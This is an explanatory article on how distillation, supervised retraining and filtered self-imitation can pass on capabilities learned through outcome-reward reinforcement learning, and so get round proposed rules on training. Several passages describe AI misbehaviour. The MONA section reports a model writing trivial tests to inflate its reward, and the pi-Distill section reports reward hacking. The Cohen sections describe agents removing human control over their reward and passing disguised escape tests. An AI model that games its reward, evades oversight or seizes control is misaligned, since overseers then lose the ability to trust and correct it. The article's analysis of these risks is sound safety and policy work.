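# Distillation and supervised retraining as ways to launder reinforcement-learned capabilities

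## Outcome rewards, imitation and the gap in rules about training

AI developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it achieves, to teach skills such as repairing software or working through a long problem. A developer can then pass those skills to a second model by training it to imitate the first, which is called distillation. The developer can also keep the first model and train it further on written examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the finished model's last stage of training uses no rewards. Some safety proposals would restrict how developers train models, but a limit on one training method may achieve little if the results of that method can reach users through another.

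### Three ways to train a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower −log p, a penalty that shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained this way on 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025). The procedure does not depend on what happens in the world after the model produces a token.

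Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It is also called imitation, because the model learns to reproduce the examples. Either people or another model can write them. The latter case is called distillation, in which a teacher model supplies its outputs, or its probabilities for each token, and a student model learns to match them. For agents, meaning models that issue commands and read the results, the examples are trajectories, which are full records of a model's reasoning, its actions and their results on one task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes imitation of a teacher's trajectories as a common way to train agents that work in a computer terminal. The student learns to produce the teacher's next action, given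 everything that has happened so far.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples to copy. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and the training procedure makes choices that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely. The source of the score varies widely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make chat assistants more helpful, the score reflects which answers people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates outcome RL, which rewards only the final answer, from process RL, which rewards intermediate reasoning steps. An outcome reward therefore depends on how a task ends, not on whether anyone approved each step.

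### One reward for fifty decisions

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to fix bugs. Each task begins with a bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and an isolated copy of the project. The agent searches the files, edits them and runs commands, reading the output each time, often for dozens of steps. When it submits a patch, it receives a reward of 1 if the patch passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The only other signal is a penalty for attempts that run too long.

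The agent makes dozens of decisions in each attempt at a problem but receives only one reward, at the end. It attempts each problem ten times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. If three attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so a success scores about +1.5 and a failure about −0.65. The training procedure applies this score to every token of the attempt. A pointless command in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely along with the useful ones, which can destabilise training, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out.

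Rewarding only the final outcome is crude, but it works. The model that Golubev and colleagues started from solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. A warm-up round of supervised tuning raised that to 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. Those scores are old now, but the recipe is still in use. *SWE-Master* (2026) also follows supervised tuning with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. Such a reward conveys little information. About a fifth of attempts ran out of time or turns before submitting anything, and they received a reward of 0 however much progress they had made. Training eventually collapsed. The fix was to force unfinished attempts to submit their code as it stood and to adjust the reward.

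The horizon is the number of steps over which a reward can influence earlier actions. In the bug-fixing task it is the whole attempt, since a passed test makes even the first command more likely. In general, reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the current step counts, and the horizon is one. A developer can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps. A discount makes distant rewards fade gradually; a cutoff removes them from the sum.

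### Why some researchers want a limit

One reason to shorten the horizon is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. With a long horizon, a model can learn to use early steps to rig a later evaluation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind produced this behavior on a small scale in *MONA*. They had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code, which they scored against those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code would pass. Its reward rose, but its score on separate, better tests stayed low.

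Their alternative optimises each step on its own. An overseer adds a second reward for steps that look helpful for the rest of the task, judged without seeing how things turn out, so that the model doesn't become useless at long tasks. Models trained this way earned less of the measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, and the longer ones took place in a toy grid world, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how large its effect would be over hundreds of steps. A model trained this way would also be unlikely to find a move such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players before it proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They also concede that it removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, so a model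 that learned to favour such tricks elsewhere in its training could still use them.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, describes a much worse problem than rigged tests. If a very capable system aims to maximise its reward, people who can withhold that reward threaten its objective, so it has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward if it gets the chance. The article extends this argument from reinforcement learning to any agent that plans far ahead.

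Michael Cohen argued in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American policy group, that very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising it requires eliminating whatever might interrupt it. The full argument, from an earlier paper, also assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, does not rule out in advance that seizing control of its own reward signal would be worthwhile, and can experiment with that signal without losing much. It further assumes that a successful takeover is possible. The argument does not describe a particular existing model. Cohen regarded the chatbots of the time as reinforcement learners, but "just not very strong ones", with most of their strength coming from imitation of human text. By July 2026,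 however, *From Outcomes to Actions* described reinforcement learning as widely adopted for improving language models on complex decision-making tasks.

Cohen sees a problem with the usual approach of testing a system before banning it. A test of whether a system would escape human control must offer either a real opportunity to escape, which is reckless, or a fake one. A system that recognises the fake has every reason to behave, since it must pass to be deployed. Trick tests might work on successive generations of models and then fail on the first that recognises them, and years of good results would give no warning. The article therefore proposes to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

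### What counts as a long-term planning agent

The interviewer read out the article's definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition depends on what the algorithm is designed to do, rather than on how a system behaves in tests, which would be odd given the argument above, or strictly on its training history. Cohen called agents trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning the central example.

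Training matters again when a regulator has to decide which of these agents are capable enough to forbid. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its training used enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, and Osogami observes that the amount of training computation is the only specific criterion they suggest. In the interview, Cohen also mentioned the "training regime" and was willing to exempt systems that are basically "pure human imitations". Cohen argued that such a system will not use its abilities for radically superhuman ends, however well it imitates people.

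That exemption is reasonable for a model that imitates people. It is much harder to justify for a model that imitates a reward-trained agent, because the behavior it copies is no longer limited to what a person would do. A lawyer could argue either way about whether such a copy is a long-term planning agent, since its developer designed it to predict another model's next action, but that action is a step in a plan selected by long-horizon rewards. Osogami's proposal avoids this question by limiting how many steps an agent may take autonomously, regardless of how it was developed. In the simplest version, an agent could take T steps in a row once sequences of T − 1 steps are known to carry very low risk.

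### Is reinforcement learning the right target?

Some critics think the focus on reinforcement learning is misplaced, because the term is too broad to be a good guide to danger. Even ordinary pretraining formally counts as reinforcement learning if each token is treated as an action and the reward is the negative of the prediction loss. These critics think people should worry about how much room the training leaves for solutions that nobody anticipated. For example, one bug-fixing agent might earn a reward only when the tests pass, while another is scored on how closely each of its commands matches an expert's. Both learn by reinforcement, but the second has hardly more freedom than a model trained to imitate the expert directly.

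The critics add that even the first agent has less freedom than it seems, since a model that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. The bug-fixing experiment partly supports this. Golubev and colleagues discarded every group of ten attempts that gave no learning signal, and later dropped problems that the agent had never solved. Yet the training did more than make existing successes reliable. Given ten tries per problem, the model solved 43% of the benchmark before reinforcement learning and 58% after it.

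*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online essay from the months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model, tolerates RLHF on the ground that it mostly steers abilities a model already has. The essay objects to "open-ended RL", which makes models more capable by rewarding them for solving hard problems. It argues that this rewards planning ahead and makes a model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because only the final result counts. One commenter doubted that RLHF was so different. At any given level of capability, the commenter would also rather have a weak text generator that reinforcement learning has taught to reason in readable steps than a stronger one that does more of its reasoning out of sight. The author replied that the level of capability should not be taken as given, since the first priority is to stay below a dangerous one. Much of the dispute depends on this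 point, because someone who expects capability to rise regardless will compare methods at equal capability, and reinforcement learning then looks much better.

The objection that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category is strong against a rule that simply forbids it. The objection is weaker against a rule about outcome rewards and horizon, because a sparse, distant reward places the fewest constraints on what a model learns to do. It also applies to the view that imitation is safe by definition. If the name of a method predicts little about the resulting model, using supervised learning to copy a reward-trained model does not by itself make the copy harmless.

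### An example rule and four models

A hypothetical rule might forbid developers from training a model with outcome rewards on tasks longer than 100 steps, where a step is one action and the response to it. The 100-step limit is arbitrary, and other rules are possible. The bug-fixing agent above takes dozens of steps per task, so it would probably be legal. We can apply this rule to four models.

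| Model | Starting weights | Last training stage | Route by which long-horizon rewards reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | An ordinary pretrained model | Outcome rewards on tasks of 300 steps | Its own training |
| C | Fresh weights, unconnected with B | Imitation of B's trajectories | The examples it copies |
| D | B's weights | Supervised fine-tuning on new examples | The weights it starts from |
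| E | Random weights | Pretraining on web text | Text on the web that models like B wrote |

B breaks the rule. But suppose an inspector examines only the last training stage of each model, asking for the data and the formula the developer used to adjust the weights. For C, D and E, the data are text and the formula is a penalty for poor next-token prediction. Neither includes a reward, so all three pass.

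They pass for different reasons. B is a weight ancestor of D, meaning that D's training started from B's parameters, so the forbidden training happened to an earlier state of the same network. B is a data ancestor of C, meaning that the developer trained C on B's outputs but copied none of B's parameters into it. E also has data ancestors, though nobody chose them. A model's lineage is this whole family tree, including the training each member went through.

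Laundering here means obtaining the results of a restricted training method in a model whose own last training stages do not use it. This includes cases in which nobody did anything wrong, though the word suggests a culprit. Developers usually distill models to save money, since a small student that can do most of what a large teacher does is cheaper to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, openly released small students of its reasoning model R1. D's developer may only have wanted a more polite version of B, and E's developer may only have collected web pages.

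## Copying a reinforcement-trained model by supervised learning

The developer of model C needs only text from B. The developer starts with an ordinary pretrained model and collects prompts, such as maths problems or bug reports. B attempts each prompt, usually several times, and the developer saves all of B's output, discards attempts that are unreadable, repetitive or wrong, and trains C to predict the rest.

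AI companies routinely distill their own models. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, cheaper versions of larger Gemini models, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Outsiders can also distill a model by buying access as ordinary customers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner cautions that distillation cannot fully reproduce a model, though it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work.

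### What the student learns to match

Let hₜ stand for everything that comes before token t: the prompt, the teacher's earlier reasoning and actions, and any replies from the computer. Let q(v | hₜ) be the probability that the student gives to v as the next token. For one saved attempt, the loss is the pretraining penalty added up over the teacher's text:

L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | hₜ)

where yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote. This is the standard cross-entropy loss, which *SWE-Critix* (2026), for instance, uses to train a model that judges the work of coding agents. With agents, developers often skip the tokens that the teacher did not write. *SWE-Master* leaves the output of commands out of the sum, so that its student learns to choose commands rather than to predict what the computer will print.

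An older form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, uses the teacher's probabilities as well. If p(v | hₜ) is the teacher's probability for v, the loss becomes

L_prob = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | hₜ) log q(v | hₜ)

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to a token that starts a search of the code and 30% to one that opens a file. A saved attempt records only the token it happened to pick, while the probabilities reveal both options and their weights, so the student learns more from each position. But the developer needs those probabilities at every position, which normally means running the teacher's weights, and the two models have to divide text into tokens in the same way. L_text needs only the words.

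If the teacher's probabilities are hidden, the student needs more samples to copy the teacher, but the training target stays the same. If the teacher meets the same situation many times, about 70% of its attempts will search and 30% will open the file, and a student that minimises L_text will settle on those proportions too. If the developer discards the failed attempts, the student instead learns how the teacher behaves when it succeeds, and the choice of training examples then depends on how each task ended.

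### DeepSeek's experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) directly compares copying with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained a 671-billion-parameter base model by rewarding correct final answers and a required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek made R1 itself through a longer process that alternated supervised tuning with reinforcement learning.

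DeepSeek then assembled 804,745 examples for its students. About 600,000 of them contained reasoning. DeepSeek sampled these from a version of the model that had been through only the first of R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning, took several attempts per prompt, kept the correct ones and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions, and came largely from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The students therefore learned to reason from an intermediate version of R1, which any record of their ancestry would have to include.

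The students were six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the examples for two or three passes, without reinforcement learning. To test whether a small model could have learned as much directly through reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of one student, that way for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science.

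| Test (% correct) | Qwen2.5-32B after imitation | Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The imitator's win on every test doesn't show that imitation is the better way to learn. It copied solutions that reinforcement learning had already found in a teacher about twenty times its size, while the other model had to find its own. Creating the supervised data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 142,000 for training R1 and its predecessor. DeepSeek concluded that pushing past current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A rule that stopped everyone from training such a teacher would therefore leave much less to copy, but once a teacher exists,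 copying it takes little compute.

The example rule would not have applied to any of this. Nearly all the examples pair one question with one answer, so none contains a 100-step task, even though they average more than 5,000 tokens.

### A thousand examples or a million

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They chose hard and varied questions, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. It rose to 17 when they also made the model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" when it was about to stop.

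The paper's own grader marked only 53.6% of the examples as correct, so the student evidently did not need every example to be correct. The choice of questions seems to have mattered more. Training on a thousand random examples from the same pool gave a score of 36.7%, compared with 50% for the selected examples. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but the test is too small for that difference to count as an improvement.

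Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that fine-tuning just activated the ability. If so, the student may have learned to think at length without gaining much new skill, and s1 is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. But DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored more than 20 points higher.

Smaller students seem to need more data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose training examples and built a dataset of 1.2 million. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025 after supervised tuning alone, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. Earlier versions of the dataset produced scores of 25% with 114,000 examples and 39% with about a million. The questions also changed between versions, so size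 explains only part of the improvement.

Two of their findings complicate regulation. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, so a developer could drop the filter, the only step that uses outcomes, and lose little. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the target tests. A rule that restricts copying only for the strongest models might therefore miss the most useful teachers.

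### Copying agents

Imitating whole trajectories works well for software agents. Using only supervised tuning, *SWE-Lego* (2026) reached 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified with an 8-billion-parameter model and 52.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reached 52.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and lists another supervised agent, OpenSWE-32B, at 62.4%.

The reward-trained agent of Golubev and colleagues scored 39% on the same benchmark in 2025. Teachers and starting models have improved since, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. But a developer barred from using outcome rewards can still build a strong bug-fixing agent if it has someone else's agent to copy. It is less clear how much of the teachers' skill came from long-horizon rewards.

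Many commercial developers hide their models' reasoning and show only a summary along with the actions, which ought to make copying harder. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tested how much harder. They collected successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model whose reasoning they could either include or leave out. One set of tasks was TravelPlanner, in which an agent uses tools to plan a trip, and the other came from τ-Bench, in which it helps the customers of an online shop. These are the results for one student, Qwen3-8B:

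| Training | TravelPlanner (%) | τ-Bench retail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, reasoning included | 26.0 | 16.5 |
| Imitation, actions only | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitation with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| π-Distill, best version for each test | 44.1 | 31.1 |
| The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.0 | 51.3 |

Hiding the teacher's reasoning made no consistent difference to Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned well and could presumably supply its own. A weaker student, a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, scored 15.2% on τ-Bench when trained with the reasoning and 0.7% without it. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives some protection, but the least against developers who start with the best models.

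π-Distill, which achieved the impressive scores, combines imitation with task rewards. One network plays both teacher and student. The teacher reads hints drawn from DeepSeek-V3.1's successful actions before attempting a task, and the student attempts it without them. Training rewards success and penalises differences between the two roles, so that what works with the hints carries over to working without them. Because the method uses task rewards, the example rule would forbid it on tasks longer than 100 steps. The tool for passing a customer to a human agent also kept leading to reward hacking, a familiar problem, so Penaloza and colleagues had to remove it.

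*CoT-Proxy* (2026) uses no rewards. It trains the student on the teacher's actions with the reasoning left blank, and penalizes departures from the student's original behaviour. The student's own reasoning is then turned back on for testing. Students of 4 and 32 billion parameters trained this way learned to handle both bug fixing and AppWorld, another benchmark of long tasks.

Students also copy their teachers' working habits to some extent. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its trajectories. The student had learned the teacher's full range of actions but used them in less varied ways. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher more closely might help a student succeed, but the evidence is thin. The student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared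 19.3%.

### How small errors add up

No student copies its teacher perfectly, and on a long task small errors can accumulate. During training, the student's input always contains the teacher's previous actions, but in use it contains the student's own. One odd command can put the student in a situation the teacher never encountered. Because it has no examples of what to do there, its next command is more likely to be wrong as well.

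Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose that the student picks a different action from its teacher with probability ε at each step, and that each bad step costs one point. Over a task of H steps, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the student loses at most about

min(H, εH²)

points compared with the teacher. The square appears because a single mistake can spoil everything after it. By step t, the chance that the student has gone astray is at most εt. If it never finds its way back, its expected loss at that step is also at most εt, and adding this up over all H steps gives about εH²/2.

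Take a student that deviates once per 1,000 steps on average. The chance that it gets through H steps without deviating at all is 0.999^H, which works out as follows:

| Length of task | Chance of no deviation | Expected bad steps, if it never recovers | Expected bad steps, if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 90% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 300 steps | 74% | 41 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 steps | 37% | 368 | 1 |

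Lengthening the task from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the damage by about 75 if the student cannot recover, but only by 10 if it can. The 37% is not a success rate, because many deviations are harmless. For example, two different searches may turn up the same file.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) also derives a quadratic worst case for language models, treating each token as a step. Real students do far better. If a student deviated from its teacher once per 1,000 tokens, more than 99% of texts as long as DeepSeek's average example would contain at least one deviation. Yet DeepSeek's 32B student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, so most departures from the teacher's wording must be harmless or get corrected along the way.

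Theorists have also found that quadratic growth in the loss of reward can sometimes be avoided. The quadratic bound cannot be improved for plain imitation if all you know is the error per step, as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes. But the error per step isn't fixed, because a longer trajectory also gives the student more steps to learn from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the loss in reward need not grow with the length of the task at all if the student trains with the −log p loss, the student can represent the teacher's behaviour, and the total reward for a task is capped. Bug fixing meets the last condition, since passing the tests is worth 1 however long it takes. A student much smaller than its teacher may well be unable to represent the teacher's behaviour.

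Copying errors are a worse problem for robots than for language models, which choose from a finite list of tokens. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a joint, errors can grow exponentially, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent this.

### When students recover

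A student is more likely to recover from mistakes if its training examples show how. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that keeping only clean successes can remove examples of the teacher noticing and fixing a mistake. Another remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher gives feedback on situations that the student itself gets into.

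*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested ways to train a student model on failed attempts as well as successful ones. The data were about 25,000 software trajectories, 61% of which had not solved the problem, and the student was a 32-billion-parameter model that initially solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Imitating all the trajectories raised this to 28.5%, and imitating only the successes raised it to 30.9%. The best result, 32.2%, came from training on all the trajectories but leaving out of the loss any steps that another model had marked as bad. The student could still read those steps, so it could learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make one. Each score has a margin of error of about a point, so the advantage over using only successes is slight. Even imitating all the trajectories, failures included, produced most of the gain.

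Adding more mistakes to the examples doesn't help by itself. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared the shortest and longest successful trajectories from one teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. The long ones averaged 3.8 turns with errors, against 2.7 for the short ones, and so presumably contained more recoveries. But a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the long ones scored 12.7%, while one trained on the short ones scored 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the strongest students even though it was the weakest of the teachers at solving tasks. In OpenThoughts, too, the best model was not the best teacher.

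A model trained on successful trajectories can also learn bad habits that happened not to prevent success, such as guessing without evidence or repeating steps without making progress. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) selected for good intermediate steps as well as a good outcome, which raised scores by up to 10.8 points over ordinary imitation of successful trajectories.

How much an agent's mistakes matter also depends on the task. A coding agent that types a broken command gets an error message and can try again, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back. Most of the evidence on copying agents comes from tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

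### Long tasks compared with short answers

Skill at long tasks seems to transfer less completely than skill at answering questions, though the comparison is rough. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, a little under two thirds of R1's score. Qwen3-8B, trained only by imitation, reached at best about a third of its teacher's score on τ-Bench. But DeepSeek had about 600,000 reasoning examples, while Penaloza and colleagues had about 16,000 trajectories for τ-Bench, so the amount of data could account for much of the difference.

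Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, found that imitation helped little even on mathematics when the student had to use tools. Copying a much larger teacher raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests from 21.3% to 22.5%, while reinforcement learning with outcome rewards raised it to 26.1%. DeepSeek found the opposite, so neither method is always better. Choi and colleagues also found that imitators generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee good generalisation either. Penaloza and colleagues' models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did worse on seven unfamiliar sets of search questions than before any training.

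Copying works better when a developer builds B and C from the same pretrained model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can then match a reward-trained expert. It also notes that agents tend to copy a single kind of task well but get worse when developers combine several, although careful tuning largely avoided this in its own experiments. The teacher also needs to be clearly better than the student. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) dropped one teacher-student pairing from its research tasks because the teacher was only 4.6 points ahead, which left little to pass on.

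All of these tasks are shorter than the 300-step tasks Model B trained on in the running example. The terminal trajectories above averaged about ten turns, and fixing a bug typically takes dozens of steps. Research on copying behavior over tasks as long as Model B's is more theoretical than empirical.

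## Where imitation becomes reinforcement learning

The students described so far copied a teacher that already had the skill. A model can also improve by imitating its own successful attempts. The developer has the model attempt a batch of tasks, fine-tunes it on the attempts that succeeded, and repeats. Each round is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the procedure as a whole is a form of reinforcement learning, as a short calculation shows.

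### Filtering as a reward

Suppose that a model makes N attempts and N₊ of them succeed. Let Rᵢ be 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let q(yᵢ) be the probability that the model gives to the whole text of attempt i. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method from 1992, estimates the change in the weights that would raise the average reward fastest as

g_RL = (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ ∇log q(yᵢ)

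where ∇log q(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make attempt i more likely. Failures have a reward of 0, so they drop out of the sum, and every success counts once. Supervised fine-tuning on the successes alone adds up exactly the same terms but divides by N₊ instead of N:

g_SFT = (1/N₊) Σ ∇log q(yᵢ), summed over the successes only

Therefore

g_RL = (N₊/N) × g_SFT

The factor N₊/N is the success rate. Both methods move the weights in the same direction and differ only in step size. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, and *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reaches a similar result for models that train on their own correct answers.

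Because log q(yᵢ) sums over all the tokens in the attempt, the filter makes the first command of a successful attempt more likely, as well as the last. If the developer filters 300-step tasks by success, the horizon is 300 steps.

The match with REINFORCE is exact only when the samples come from the current model. After the first update, the saved attempts are slightly out of date, and a developer who trains on a whole batch of them takes a much larger step than REINFORCE would. Corrêa and colleagues show that successes from older models still fit the same framework if they are corrected for having come from a different model.

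A small example shows how far the loop can go. A model has two ways of doing a task. It picks approach A 20% of the time, and A works 90% of the time. It picks approach B the other 80% of the time, and B works 30% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, A produces 180 successes and B produces 240, so A accounts for 180 of the 420 examples that survive the filter, or 43%. A model that fits those examples perfectly will pick A 43% of the time. Repeating the procedure gives:

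| | Picks A | Picks B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80% | 42% |
| After round 1 | 43% | 57% | 56% |
| After round 2 | 69% | 31% | 72% |
| After round 3 | 87% | 13% | 82% |

Each round triples the odds of picking approach A, because A succeeds three times as often as approach B. No training run contains a reward. An inspector who opened the third run would find a standard supervised loss and a set of worked examples, 87% of which use approach A.

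Most of the improvement comes from repeating the filtering and training. Filtering once, as DeepSeek did with the examples for its R1 students, shifts the mix of behaviour, but to shift it further the developer has to collect new attempts from the improved model.

### The same loop under several names

In rejection sampling, as *UFT* (2025) describes it, a model produces several lines of reasoning for each question and the developer fine-tunes it on one that reached the correct answer. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) repeats this over several rounds. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. Expert iteration, which comes from game-playing programs, searches possible moves for better ones than the model would pick unaided, trains the model to imitate them, and then searches again with the improved model. *Tapered Off-Policy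 REINFORCE* (2025) classifies STaR and two similar methods as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward.

These methods discard the information in failures, whereas the bug-fixing agent in the first section also learned from its failures, through their negative scores. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that this kind of reinforcement learning, with rewards of 0 or 1, amounts to supervised learning on both successes and failures, except that the failures push the model away from what it did. Discarding the failures makes training more stable but seems to reduce performance somewhat. *Agent Q* (2024) found that filter-and-imitate methods tended to do worse than full reinforcement learning, particularly at reasoning.

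Corrêa and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with 1,000 tasks from each of three planning puzzles. A program checked every plan and kept the valid ones, preferring the shortest when there were several. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many tasks as before in Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It solved five times as many in Rovers, which involves planning the work of robots on Mars. The fifth-generation model also found many Blocksworld plans of up to 35 steps, while the original model's plans mostly stopped at 20.

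The model practised on the same tasks it was tested on, so these numbers are weak evidence of how it would do on new puzzles. In Blocksworld, five rounds of training on everything the model wrote raised its score from 52 tasks to 79, while training only on valid plans raised it to 154 with less than a tenth of the data. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting valid plans.

Corrêa and colleagues were mainly interested in a version of this loop that nobody runs on purpose. People who use a chatbot to write code tend to publish the code that works. If the next model trains on text from the web, those users have filtered some of its training data, and the reward is whatever made them choose what to share. The developer never specified that reward and may not know what it is.

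*CUA-Master* (2026) trains an agent to operate a computer, using verified trajectories collected over several rounds. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the same base model, with the new trajectories added to the old ones. The resulting weights have been through only one supervised run, however many rounds of selection went into the data, so someone tracing the model's history could find the repeated selection only in records of how the data was produced. The developers added a final stage of ordinary reinforcement learning with outcome rewards to get past a plateau, so they evidently didn't regard filtering as a full substitute.

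Even pretraining formally counts as reinforcement learning, as the critics in the first section observed, so the equivalence may seem too broad. *GFT* (2026) describes plain supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning too, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else, plus a weight that corrects for how rarely the model would reproduce it. The more useful distinction is whether the reward depends on matching an example, as in plain imitation, or on what happened when the model tried something, as in filtering.

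### A teacher that grades the student's own work

On-policy distillation is also hard to classify as either imitation or reinforcement learning, because the student generates the text and the teacher scores every token, including those that follow the student's mistakes.

As before, let q(v | h) be the student's probability for token v after the text h, and p(v | h) the teacher's. The score for a token the student wrote is

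score = log p(v | h) − log q(v | h)

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write that token, and negative if it would have been less likely. Take the teacher from the previous section, which starts a search of the code 70% of the time and opens a file 30% of the time. Suppose that the student searches 40% of the time and opens a file 60% of the time. Searching then earns log(0.7/0.4), or about +0.56, and opening a file earns log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69. Training makes searching more common until the two models agree, at which point both scores are zero.

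The student's average score here is −0.19. With the sign reversed, this average is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL = Σᵥ q(v | h) log [q(v | h) / p(v | h)]

Reverse KL is called "reverse" because it weights by the student's probabilities. The older loss L_prob weights by the teacher's, so it penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might do. Reverse KL mostly penalises the student for doing things the teacher wouldn't, so a student can achieve a low loss by learning only one of the teacher's behaviours.

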